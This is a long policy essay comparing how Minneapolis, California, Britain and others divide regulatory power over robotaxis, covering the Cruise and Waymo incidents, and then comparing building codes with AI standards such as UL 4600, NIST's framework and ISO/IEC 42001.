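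An independent study would have to check the number of crashes, the miles driven and the crash rate for human drivers. Crashes are the easiest to check, because a federal order requires companies to report them. The mileage comes from the company. The rate for human drivers is the most open to argument, since the researcher has to choose which drivers, streets and crashes make a fair comparison. A city with no engineers could still help check the crash count, because its police and ambulance services keep their own records of serious crashes. These could serve as a second measurement, like the engineering colleges' readings in Gujarat. Minneapolis has no driverless service yet, but it could ask cities that have one for their records.

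Even a correct figure might not apply to another city. Schwartz pointed to New York's aggressive pedestrians, large elderly population, and e-bikes that go 30 miles per hour. Waymo replied that the streets where it tested had "strong foundational similarities" with San Francisco's. In Minneapolis, the problem is snow. In October 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, which get little snow. The company has been testing in Minneapolis partly to learn how its cars handle winter.

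Software also changes, and a crash rate describes only the versions running when the company collected the data. In 2026, Waymo recalled its entire US fleet because of a software fault that could let the cars drive at speed in freeway work zones. MPR News cited the recall among critics' safety concerns in Minneapolis. Many people also drive too fast through work zones, so the recall does not show that Waymo is worse than a human driver, but a fault in shared software can affect thousands of cars at once. New York's permit would probably not have revealed this fault, because a supervised drive through Manhattan is unlikely to include a freeway work zone, though an alert monitor might have braked in time.

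Some problems hardly affect the rate of serious injuries. Cities have reported Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, and a backup of stalled Waymos disrupted San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. Bus drivers, police officers and residents can report these failures, and a city can write rules about them, such as a deadline for a company to move a stalled car.

St. Paul, next door to Minneapolis, decided to study driverless cars before choosing a rule. On October 14, the day before the failed override, its council assigned the study to the city's planning commission and asked it to suggest safeguards covering safety, data-sharing and worker protections. The commission must consult people with a stake, including disability advocates and rideshare drivers. Council president Rebecca Noecker said that human monitors might be the answer but that it was too early to tell. She also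 said the city had "breathing room" because no company was about to launch there.

This order is better than Boston's because the study can still change the result. Listing safety and worker protections separately should also make it easier to see which evidence supports which rule. But a planning commission is not a specialist body either, and drivers and disability advocates cannot tell it whether Waymo chose a fair comparison for its crash rate, so it will need someone with the expertise to judge that.

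### Mayors who want the state to decide

Frey responded that the state should write the rules. A spokesperson called the Minneapolis ordinance "a bait for the state to come in and pre-empt us", meaning that a near-ban might provoke legislators into taking away the city's power over robotaxis altogether. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, also asked his state for new standards in 2026, after Waymo cars snarled traffic at major events, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*. California already gives its state agencies most of the power over driverless cars, whereas Minnesota had not passed any rules for Frey to rely on.

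Minnesota Governor Tim Walz set up a task force in 2019, which in 2025 recommended allowing cars without drivers under new regulations. In the spring of 2026, legislators from both parties agreed that the state needed rules, but they disagreed about how safe the cars were and how they would affect the local economy, and no bill passed. MPR News reported that it was unclear whether cities had the legal authority to act in the state's place.

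Two of the bills took opposing approaches. House File 3513 would have allowed driverless services across the state and barred cities from regulating them. House File 4216 would have created an advisory board, required a study, and put a human safety operator in every commercial vehicle (Burress (2026), in *Bill Summary H.F. 4216*). The second bill is close to the Boston plan. The board's full title in the Minnesota Legislature's text of the bill mentions labor and small business but not safety.

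The threat of pre-emption was real, and Minneapolis had already objected to it. In a March letter, its lobbyist told a House committee that the city opposed the ban on local rules in House File 3513, because licenses and fees help cities keep their streets safe (Huser (2026)). Frey's position is compatible with that letter, since a mayor can want the state to set technical standards and still want the city to control licenses, fees and curbs.

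State rules would not necessarily have brought more expertise. An amendment to Minnesota's state bill, published by the Minnesota House, would have required authorization from the commissioner of public safety and a car that could reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, if its driving system failed. The state would have had more legal power than a city, and one set of forms instead of dozens. But without people who could check the software, it would have depended on the company's word that the car met this requirement.

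Massachusetts has not passed a law on driverless cars either. Two identical bills from June 2025 would have allowed driverless cars that met certain performance standards, and would have barred cities from banning or regulating them. By October, state legislation had not been "sufficiently specific or well-rounded enough to make progress", according to City of Somerville's *AV update* (2025), a set of slides from the state's transportation department.

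Massachusetts involves both the state and its cities in approving tests of driverless cars. The state reviews and approves a company's application and shares it with the cities involved. Every owner of a road in the testing plan, including a city, must then sign an agreement with the company, and the state and the road owners review the plan together. A small city can therefore refuse to let its streets be used while relying on the state to read the technical material.

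The department also ran four lunchtime sessions on driverless cars in the summer of 2025, for government staff only. They covered how governments would need to adapt, what first responders had experienced, and what data to collect. Sixty-three people from ten municipalities, four state agencies and the legislature attended. The sessions may be enough for a city official to ask a company how it calculated its crash rate, but they will not teach the official to audit driving software.

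## Leaving the technical decision to a higher level: California and Britain

California already has the arrangement Frey wanted for Minnesota, in which the state decides. Before a company can charge for robotaxi rides there, it needs a permit for the vehicles from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and another from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger carriers. Cities can protest to either agency but can't veto its decision.

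In Britain, as in California, local councils don't have to judge driving software. Britain has moved that judgment to national bodies, but local authorities can still refuse a taxi-like service in their area.

### How California divides the work

In 2012, California's legislature allowed companies to test self-driving cars on public roads. The DMV issued rules for testing with a driver in 2014 and for driverless cars in April 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing.

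The 2018 rules relied on self-certification, much as New York City's permit does. A company needed a deployment permit before it could charge passengers, and to get one it had to certify that its vehicles could obey all the rules of the road. Companies also gave local authorities written notice of where and when they would test, and gave the police a plan for dealing with the cars.

A company that was still testing had to send the DMV crash reports and a yearly count of disengagements, meaning the times its software failed or its driver had to take over. Neither duty applied once the company had a deployment permit, so the DMV's own rules entitled it to less information after the cars began carrying the public than before. Companies kept sending crash reports anyway, and a separate federal rule required them to report crashes to the federal government.

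The DMV could act quickly when something went visibly wrong. In October 2021, a test car belonging to Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer, hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV soon took away the company's permit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety agency, found that a diagnostic check could mistake a harmless rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location. The driving system then shut itself off, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV did not need this explanation to stop the testing, and a city with the same legal power could have stopped it too. NHTSA also did the harder job of judging whether Pony.ai had fixed the fault.

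### What San Francisco knew in 2023

In January 2023, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request to run a commercial service throughout the city. Its letter drew on 911 calls about driverless cars that blocked traffic or drove erratically. The reported stops lasted from a few minutes to hours and were concentrated downtown, on transit and bike routes, and on the 12% of streets where more than 68% of the city's severe and fatal crashes happen. By August, the fire department had logged more than 50 cases that year of driverless cars getting in its crews' way.

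The state had no comparable record. Stalled cars had become common, but the DMV's rules did not require companies to report them. The California State Assembly paper notes that the DMV knew of the stalls only from social media and news reports.

The city's records had weaknesses too. Officials thought they captured only a fraction of the stops, because many happened late at night and few people would think of calling 911 about a stationary car. Reports may have been concentrated on busy streets partly because more people were there to complain. The city also couldn't calculate an incident rate from its records alone, because the companies held the mileage figures. Fifty incidents in one million miles is one every 20,000 miles, while 50 in five million is one every 100,000.

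On August 10, 2023, the CPUC voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, charge for rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. City transportation and fire officials had objected. The dissenting commissioner wanted the companies to first explain more about the effect on emergency crews. One commissioner in the majority acknowledged that the agency did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers.

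Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire truck. The DMV's rules allowed it only to suspend or revoke the company's permit. The agency wanted something milder, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

San Francisco had warned about incidents like these. The city could predict them without knowing anything about software, because firefighters can tell when a car is in their way.

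### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise representatives met DMV officials the next day and showed them video of the crash. According to the DMV's later suspension order, the video ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV wrote that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It obtained the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on October 24.

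Cruise replied that it had shown the DMV the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had planned to rely on the video in their meetings with regulators instead of describing the crash themselves, that poor internet connections had disrupted the video, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. On this account, Cruise was less calculating than the DMV suggested. But in either case, the state agency responsible for the car's safety did not know about the dragging, the most important fact about the crash, because the company had not told it.

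The same thing happened at the CPUC, which waited about two weeks for the full account. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. All three agencies were relying on Cruise for the same facts, so having several regulators added less protection than it might seem to.

San Francisco might have provided a check on Cruise's account. Its firefighters had freed the woman from under the car, so they had seen where it stopped, and its police were investigating the hit-and-run. Neither could have explained why the software made the car pull over. But a routine comparison of Cruise's account with the emergency crews' reports, like the second reading at the chimney in Gujarat, might have led someone to ask how the car got from the point of impact to its final position.

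The fines were small. Cruise paid $112,500 to the CPUC for withholding information, $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 to settle a criminal case in which it admitted giving NHTSA a false report. Losing its permits did the company far more harm. Cruise never regained the right to run cars without a driver in California, and by the end of 2024 General Motors had decided to stop funding the robotaxis.

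A company may lose its permit even if it reports a bad crash honestly, so a regulator that wants candor has to treat honest companies noticeably better than dishonest ones. Pony.ai corrected its code immediately after its 2021 crash and was allowed to test again, with a safety driver, by late 2022. Cruise could not have counted on similar treatment, though, because its car, unlike Pony.ai's, had dragged someone underneath it.

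### What California changed

The legislature considered two responses in 2024. One, Senate Bill 915, would have let local governments regulate driverless cars. San Francisco passed a resolution supporting the bill, and the Teamsters (2024), a union that represents drivers, welcomed the resolution. The bill did not become law.

Assembly Bill 1777, which became law, kept the decision with the state but gave local emergency services more ways to deal with driverless cars. Companies must keep a telephone line for emergency officials and let those officials move a car or have it moved. Officials can also send a company an electronic message to keep its cars out of an area. This is a sensible division of labor, because local officials know where the emergency is and the company knows how to reroute its fleet.

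The DMV included these requirements in the revised rules it adopted on April 28, 2026. A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 had given it another example of why they mattered. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer such calls from dispatchers within 30 seconds.

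The city's records can also leave out much of the problem. During the power cut, there was about one call for every 51 stops. A single call may have covered several cars, and many stops probably needed no call, but a regulator using only the dispatchers' log would still have greatly underestimated the problem, while one using only Waymo's data would have missed the 53 minutes on hold.

The new rules require companies to report several things that the DMV previously had no right to know:

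| Subject | Before April 2026 | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes | Required only during testing | Required during testing and deployment |
| Disengagements | Required during testing | No longer required |
| Failures of the driving system | No separate report | Required during testing and deployment |
| Cars stuck in traffic lanes | No report | Required, with the duration and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle |
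| Sudden braking | No report | Required during testing, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more |

Dropping disengagements is defensible, since the count has the same weakness as New York City's count of takeovers. Sudden braking is a better measure of the risk of rear-end collisions, which made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. Choosing such a measure and setting its threshold takes some technical knowledge, and a state can do this once for every city.

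But the definition of a stuck car has a gap. A stop counts as an "immobilization" only if the car cannot continue and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. According to the California State Assembly paper, the Waymo cars that stopped during the power cut eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot, so many of those 1,593 stops might not count. A robotaxi that blocks a bus for 20 minutes causes the same delay whether or not it later drives away by itself, and a city transit agency would probably have noticed this problem in the wording.

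The DMV also began requiring companies to drive an ordinary-sized car 50,000 miles with a test driver before testing it without one. This should catch frequent faults, since a car that made a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles would make about 50 of them. But the DMV would learn almost nothing from it about rare crashes. If human drivers have one serious crash every five million miles, the illustrative rate used for New York, a car as dangerous as a human driver would have a 99% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a serious crash.

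Police officers in California can now report a driverless car that breaks a traffic law. This power took effect on July 1, 2026, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The officer leaves a notice of noncompliance in the car, and the company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The officer does not have to send the DMV a copy, and the rules set no penalty for the violation.

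So the DMV still learns of violations from the company that committed them. If one company receives 100 notices and passes on 90, it will look better than a company that receives 95 and passes on all of them. Requiring the police to send the DMV a copy of each notice would fix this, and the DMV wouldn't need engineers to do it.

### A restriction on freeways

The most useful addition may be a range of milder penalties. The DMV can now reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, exclude it from certain types of road, or require someone to be in the car. It used this power in November 2026 to ban Waymo from California's freeways.

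Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo replied that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that its cars hit nothing.

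The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents on May 18, and the company had taken corrective steps. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the DMV acted because the problem had continued anyway. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only have taken the whole fleet off the road or asked Waymo for another voluntary concession.

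The reasoning behind the ban required no special expertise. Waymo said it had fixed a problem, but the problem happened again, so the fix had not worked. A city council could have followed this reasoning, but it could not have banned the cars from every freeway in the state. Waymo responded to the ban by pausing freeway rides in all its other markets too.

The DMV apparently could not tell in advance that the first fix would fail. It will face the same difficulty when Waymo asks to return to the freeways, because under the rules a company gets a restriction lifted by submitting its own data on what it has corrected.

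The ban took effect on November 11, but the public did not learn of it until November 17. A city that depends on the state for safety decisions needs to hear about them promptly, at minimum so that its police know where the cars are allowed to operate.

### San Diego asks for local control

California's cities lack power over self-driving cars, so San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wants the state to set tougher standards. His letter to the state followed a Fourth of July backup in which more than 30 Waymos blocked the only parking area for the fireworks for hours, according to KQED. Lurie asked for cars that "perform reliably during extraordinary" conditions, a technical requirement that the state would have to write and test.

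In January 2026, the board of San Diego's transit system called on the state to restore local control and give communities the right to vote on driverless cars. It also planned formal protests to the DMV and the CPUC (Times of San Diego (2026)). Waymo nonetheless had its final approval to start service in the city by August (Aere (2026), *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*).

On September 14, the San Diego City Council unanimously passed a resolution urging state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars can operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). The resolution cannot change state law. Before the vote, KOGO News' *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?* (2026) reported that the resolution would also call for worker protections and support the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, a federal bill that would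 set national requirements for how companies work with emergency services.

These requests are compatible. A robotaxi should respond to a fire engine the same way everywhere, so a council can want national rules on that and still want to decide whether its city has robotaxis.

Jobs were prominent in the case for local control. Two council members held a news conference before the vote with transportation workers and labor leaders, and in their statement they cited the thousands of San Diegans who earn a living as taxi, rideshare and delivery drivers. Molnar reported in *The San Diego Union-Tribune* that one of them, Sean Elo-Rivera, had earlier sought local control specifically to stop Waymo. In the council members' statement, quoted in the blog post *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026), the head of a local taxi drivers' union called the cars unsafe and unfair competition.

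Safety became more prominent in November. After the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station, local transportation officials repeated that they needed more control (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). The ban confirms that the cars had a serious fault, but it only partly supports the officials' case because the state acted on the fault. The trolley incident is closer to what a city can judge for itself, because San Diego's transit agency has knowledge of its stations that the state lacks.

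In September 2025, the head of Los Angeles's transportation department similarly recommended that the city support state and federal bills that "prioritize local control" over whether to deploy driverless services (Rubio-Cornejo (2025), in *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles*).

Central control can also cause delays. In July 2026, a state agency's late decision was keeping Waymo out of parts of Northern and Southern California and preventing it from charging for rides in its newest vehicle, according to Ars Technica (2026). When one office decides for the whole state, a backlog there delays the service even in cities that want it.

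### Britain's local consent

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides the decision differently. The Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves new vehicle models for sale, assesses whether a car can drive itself safely and legally. It can limit its approval to particular streets or conditions, for example by excluding snow. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which also oversees trucks and buses, handles permits for passenger services on behalf of the transport secretary. But the DVSA cannot permit a service that resembles a taxi without the consent of every taxi-licensing authority in whose area it may run.

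These authorities are mostly local councils. They license taxis and private hire vehicles (cars booked in advance), check drivers' backgrounds and hear complaints. Most have no reason to employ anyone who understands driving software. London is an exception because its licensing authority is Transport for London, a large agency with many engineers.

The government's guidance for local bodies, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), sets out how an application should proceed in England:

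1. The company discusses its plans with the authority and may change them in response.
2. The company applies to the DVSA, which makes an initial assessment.
3. If the DVSA is satisfied that the application can go ahead, it asks the authority for consent.
4. The authority has six weeks to say yes or no.
5. If the authority consents, the DVSA decides whether to grant the permit and on what conditions.
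6. The DVSA monitors the service and enforces the permit.

The first step is voluntary, but it is the authority's only chance to negotiate. The authority cannot attach conditions when it approves the formal request, such as requiring the company to keep off the high street at closing time. It must either persuade the company to change the application before the formal request arrives or refuse the request.

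An authority that doesn't respond, or that refuses without giving written reasons, is treated as having consented. This puts the burden on the authority and keeps a council from blocking a service by losing the paperwork. But a small council with a slow committee could consent to a robotaxi service by accident.

### What an authority can consider

The Act gives no list of grounds for refusing. The guidance suggests some topics:

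- whether the service fits local transport and environmental plans and existing taxi policy
- where the cars will run, and where they will pick up and drop off passengers
- what they will do between trips, including parking, charging and driving around empty
- how many there will be, of what model, and what fuel they use
- when the service will run and how accessible it will be

A licensing officer can understand all of these. The guidance also says authorities have no duty to assess whether the vehicle drives safely, because the national agencies do that. But it does not forbid them to consider safety, and it has no legal force. A council that distrusts the cars could refuse because of its own opinion of the software, even if nobody there is qualified to assess it.

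The authority works mainly from the application and what it learns in earlier discussions. It may also consult the fire service, the police and the traffic authority, which manages the roads. The DVSA must itself consult these bodies if the service is likely to affect them substantially, but none of them can refuse consent.

This is an odd choice, because the bodies that know most about the streets have less power than the one that licenses taxis. In parts of England, the district council licenses taxis and the county council runs the roads. San Francisco's best evidence came from its firefighters and transit staff. In Britain, their counterparts would have to persuade the DVSA or the licensing authority to act on what they had seen.

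The guidance also describes no way for the authority to withdraw its consent. If the cars start causing trouble, the DVSA can restrict, suspend or withdraw the permit after considering the authority's views. A company needs the authority's consent again to add vehicles, so a cautious council may do best to insist on a small fleet at first.

In one respect, Britain has avoided California's mistake. During the pilot stage, police and councils can issue ordinary penalty notices to driverless cars, and the government has promised a portal where they can report these to the DVSA and give other feedback. The national regulator will then hear about violations from the people who saw them. It is less certain what information police and councils will get back. When the guidance was published in March 2026, the government was still developing a framework for reporting on the pilots.

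### An early start with few results

The government had planned to open the scheme with the rest of the Act in the second half of 2027, but brought it forward to allow small pilots. The permit rules came into force on May 15, 2026. Permits can last up to five years, and the government is not charging for them yet, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation*.

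Until the full Act applies, the Vehicle Certification Agency assesses the pilots' cars under a 2018 law, and permit holders have extra duties, such as updating software and maintaining the vehicles. A company can also run a pilot with a safety driver, who must hold a taxi or private hire license. Under the full system, an authorized company, probably the developer or manufacturer, will be responsible for keeping each car up to self-driving standards, and withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. The provision on withholding information is aimed at behavior like Cruise's, but the earliest services will run before it fully applies.

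The scheme has been open for less than seven months and its pilots are small, so there is not yet a useful record of how authorities use their veto. Harder cases will probably come later, when commercial operators will want to cover whole urban areas. The government does not expect any pilot to cross a boundary between licensing authorities.

### Who should be able to say no?

The British division of powers gives each body the question it is better equipped to answer. Whether a car can recognize a pedestrian at night is a technical question with the same answer in every town, but if a town might get 200 more cars circling its center, its voters should decide whether they want them. Unlike the Minneapolis council, which combined jobs and safety in one monitor requirement, a British council could openly refuse consent because of jobs, without having to present the refusal as a safety finding.

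Critics of local consent can object that a veto with no stated grounds can be used to protect incumbents, and that taxi drivers are well placed to ask for protection because the licensing authority deals with them every week. This objection has some support in San Diego, where the campaign for local control began partly as an effort to stop Waymo and protect drivers' jobs. If the cars are as much safer than human drivers as Waymo's figures suggest, refusing them to protect jobs will also lead to some avoidable injuries, and the people injured will not know that the decision affected them.

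The requirement for written reasons helps a little because companies can dispute the reasons and voters can read them, although the Act provides no specific right of appeal. Listing the permitted grounds for refusal in law would help more, but a council could still present concern for taxi drivers as concern about congestion. More modestly, the DVSA could send each authority an estimate of how the service would affect injuries, along with the request for consent. The council could still refuse, but it would know the likely consequences for safety.

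Each additional authority with a veto also makes it less likely that all of them will consent. Suppose a service would cover ten licensing areas, and each authority independently has a 90% chance of consenting. The chance that all ten consent is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The company could leave out the areas that refused, but its cars would have to turn back at invisible boundaries in the middle of a city. Real authorities would probably influence one another, which could make agreement more or less likely.

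Pre-emption avoids these problems, because under California's system no city can keep out a safe service to protect an industry, and companies face one set of rules. It suits a technology whose risks are the same everywhere and whose regulator is competent. But it also removes a company's main reason to listen to a city. Before the CPUC's vote in August 2023, San Francisco could offer evidence, but Cruise and Waymo did not need its agreement. Under Britain's system, they would have had to address the fire department's complaints or risk a refusal.

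If San Francisco had had Britain's power that summer, it would probably have refused, with good reason, to let either company expand. That might have reduced the number of blocked fire engines, but it would not have revealed the fault that made a Cruise car drag a pedestrian, because the city's logs contained no sign of it. A refusal would also have held back Waymo, whose request was the one the county had opposed in January and whose safety record has since turned out much better than Cruise's. The city had good evidence about obstruction but little about which company's cars were more likely to injure someone.

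A state could get most of the benefit of San Francisco's knowledge without giving the city a veto. It could require the DMV to collect fire, police and transit records directly, compare them with companies' reports, and answer a city's objections in writing before approving an expansion. This would cost little and would not let a council block a service to protect jobs. It would not satisfy San Diego, whose council wants to decide whether to have the cars at all.

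## Borrowed standards: building codes and their AI counterparts

California and Britain took the technical decision about driverless cars away from local government. American towns make their own decisions about buildings but borrow the technical rules. A town with one inspector and no structural engineer can approve houses that have to survive fires, earthquakes and hurricanes, because other organizations have already done most of the engineering.

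### How a small town regulates a roof

Five kinds of organization share the work:

1. A private body drafts a model code, which is a set of rules for governments to adopt. The International Code Council (ICC), a nonprofit association, publishes the main American codes for buildings and houses and revises them every three years. Anyone can propose a change. Committees that include builders, engineers and officials debate it, and members who represent governments cast the final votes.
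2. A state or town adopts an edition by name, which lawyers call adoption by reference. An ordinance of a few lines can give legal force to hundreds of pages, and the town can add its own amendments.
3. Laboratories such as UL (formerly Underwriters Laboratories) test building products and certify the ones that pass.
4. Trained inspectors check the plans before construction and visit the site during it. They can stop the work if it breaks the code.
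5. Insurers use grades of local enforcement. Verisk, a company that supplies data to insurers, scores towns from 1 (best) to 10 on such things as the edition in force and the inspectors' training and workload. Insurers can charge less where the score is good.

A simplified calculation shows how little engineering this leaves for the inspector. The pressure of wind on a building, in pounds per square foot, is roughly 0.00256 × V², where V is the wind speed in miles per hour, though real codes also adjust for height, terrain and roof shape. Suppose the code's map gives a town a design speed of 150 mph. The pressure is then 0.00256 × 150² = 57.6 pounds per square foot. If each joint between the roof and the wall holds down 30 square feet of roof, the wind can pull on it with about 1,730 pounds of force. A laboratory pulls metal straps until they fail to find which can take that load. The inspector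 then only has to check that the builder has used an approved strap and the right nails.

### How much the codes save

FEMA, the federal emergency-management agency, estimated in 2020 that 18.1 million American buildings built to a higher code standard were saving about $1.6 billion a year in disaster losses, or about $88 per building. The savings are much larger in dangerous places. For a new $300,000 home exposed to hurricanes, FEMA estimated that the code's requirements would cost an extra $4,500 and avoid $1,600 in losses a year.

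The home builders' trade association, NAHB, objected in *FEMA Study Shows Resilience Value of Building Codes but Understates Cost Impact* (2020) that FEMA's cost estimate was too low. Its members have an obvious interest in cheaper rules, but the objection may be right for some places. For the home exposed to hurricanes, savings of $1,600 a year for 30 years are worth about $19,900 today at a discount rate of 7%. Those savings would exceed the cost even if FEMA had underestimated it by a factor of four. The average saving of $88 a year is worth only about $1,100 on the same basis, so costly requirements could easily lose money where disasters are rare.

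FEMA's figures are estimates of damage that did not happen. Insurance claims after Hurricane Charley hit Florida in 2004 give more direct evidence. AIR Worldwide's *Why Building Code Standards and Enforcement Matter* reports that an insurers' research institute found modern, enforced codes reduced the number of residential claims by 60% and their severity by 42%. Together, these would reduce the total cost of claims by about 77%, since 0.40 × 0.58 ≈ 0.23. Some of the difference may be due to newer roofs, which homes built under a modern code also tend to have.

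### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew hit south Florida on August 24, 1992, with winds of 165 mph. It damaged or destroyed more than 125,000 homes and left about 250,000 people homeless, according to Claims Journal (2007). Until then, south Florida had a reputation for some of the strongest building codes in the country.

A paper on the Organization of American States website calls the inspectors' failure to monitor and enforce the rules "a primary reason for much of the damage". AXA XL's *Remembering Hurricane Andrew's lessons, 30 years later* says inspectors had not kept up with a building boom. The Los Angeles Times' *Shoddy Housing Poses New Woes for Floridians* reported evidence of sloppy workmanship and of "neglectful or even corrupt" inspectors.

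A building code that requires a strap doesn't protect a house if the builder leaves the strap out. An inspector has to check for it before the builder closes the ceiling, so a missed visit is hard to make up for later.

Claims Journal lists outdated codes themselves among the causes, alongside poor construction and inspection. According to FEMA, Florida had since 1974 let each local government choose one of four codes, then amend and enforce it as it saw fit.

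South Florida strengthened its code in 1994, and the state replaced local choice of codes with a single Florida Building Code in 2002. *Evolution of Insurance Incentives for Wind-Resistant Construction since Hurricane Andrew* describes how the state also required property insurers to recognize the new code's benefits in the rates they filed by February 2003. Verisk also began grading local enforcement in the years after Hurricane Andrew. Insurers are useful monitors because they lose money when an inspector misses something.

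### What a town gives up by borrowing

Adopted editions go out of date. A town still using the ICC's 2015 codes has missed the revisions of 2018, 2021 and 2024. In the roof example, an old map with a design speed of 120 mph instead of 150 would require straps that hold only about 1,110 pounds, 36% less. According to Building Design+Construction's account of FEMA's study, model codes saved about $27 billion from 2000 to 2016 and would have saved twice as much if all new construction had followed them.

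A legislature can keep its code up to date by adopting "the most recent edition" of a standard, including future editions. But then a private committee can change local law without a vote by elected officials, as it can under New York City's rule on training driverless-car operators.

Committee members may also have interests of their own. In 2019, The New York Times reported that an undisclosed agreement with the ICC had given the home builders' association four of the 11 voting seats on two committees that review changes to the residential code. Builders belong in the discussion because they know what a requirement costs and whether a crew can carry it out. Government members cast the final vote, which provides some protection.

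Borrowing also creates laws that people may have to pay to read. Standards bodies usually hold the copyright in what they write, and argue that sales pay for the drafting. When Peter Veeck posted the building codes of two small north Texas towns on his website, the organization that wrote them objected. In 2002, a federal appeals court ruled that once a place enacts a model code, anyone may copy it as that place's law. In 2023, another appeals court allowed the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org to post standards that federal rules incorporate.

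Europe's top court reached a similar result in 2024, finding an overriding public interest in disclosing standards that support EU law, as the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) acknowledges. Access matters especially to a lay body that relies on complaints, because people can't report a violation of a rule they have never seen.

### Three standards for AI and driverless cars

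A government could borrow many existing AI documents. The three best known are UL 4600, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers driverless cars and other autonomous products. It requires the company to write a safety case, made up of claims about the product's safety, arguments for them, and supporting evidence. Its long lists of hazards prompt the company to consider ones it might have missed. The company must also get an independent assessment and keep measuring after launch whether its assumptions hold, but the standard does not set a maximum crash rate.

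The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its framework in 2023. Anyone can read it for free, and following it is voluntary. It groups a company's work under four headings:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for risks
- **Map:** work out where the system will be used and whom it could harm
- **Measure:** test for those harms and track them
- **Manage:** decide what to do about them, and in what order

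In 2024, NIST added a profile to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The profile covers 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions for managing them. Neither the framework nor the profile specifies how much risk is acceptable.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, requires an organization to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess how its systems could affect people. The organization must compare its safeguards with a list of 38 and justify leaving any out. It must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An outside auditor can certify that the organization does all this, but the certificate covers its management system and does not show that a particular product is safe.

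The roof strap has to achieve a measurable result, whereas these documents mostly require a company to follow and document a process. Suppose two employers use hiring software and want ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. One decides to stop using any tool with an impact ratio below 0.8, and the other sets its limit at 0.5. Both could be certified if they explain their choice, monitor the results and act when a tool falls below their limit. By contrast, when New York City borrowed the impact ratio from federal practice, it required the measurement but set no limit.

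There are good reasons to standardize the process instead of setting a numerical threshold. A single threshold could not cover a chatbot, a car and a system that reads X-rays, and nobody yet knows the right threshold for many AI risks. Companies would also design their products to meet the threshold, even if it turned out to be a poor measure of safety. A company required to search for hazards, by contrast, may find one that no committee had thought of.

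But a process standard leaves more work for the official who has to enforce it:

| Requirement | What a clerk can check | What takes an expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roof straps | The approved strap and nails are in place | Nothing, unless the design is unusual |
| UL 4600 | A safety case and an independent assessment exist | Whether the evidence shows that the car is safe |
| NIST framework | The company has written policies and risk assessments | Whether it ran the right tests |
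| ISO/IEC 42001 | The certificate is current | Whether the safeguards work |

With a building code, the hard technical work is done before the rule reaches the town. Under UL 4600, the company does that work in its safety case, and someone still has to judge whether the case is sound. An independent assessor can help, but the company usually chooses and pays the assessor, as factories did with their auditors under Gujarat's old rules.

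AI rules also lack much of the other support that building codes have. A laboratory can test one strap and certify thousands of identical ones, but a company may change its software every week, so a test of one version may not hold for the next. Cities have no established profession of AI inspectors to hire from, and insurers have no equivalent of Verisk's score for how well a city enforces its AI rules. Engineers could walk through neighborhoods after Andrew and see which roofs had failed, but biased hiring software leaves no visible damage, so it is harder to learn which requirements worked.

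### Texas and Colorado

Texas gives companies a limited reward for following a borrowed framework. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* prohibits several uses of AI, such as deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and penalties for a violation that a company cannot fix range from $80,000 to $200,000.

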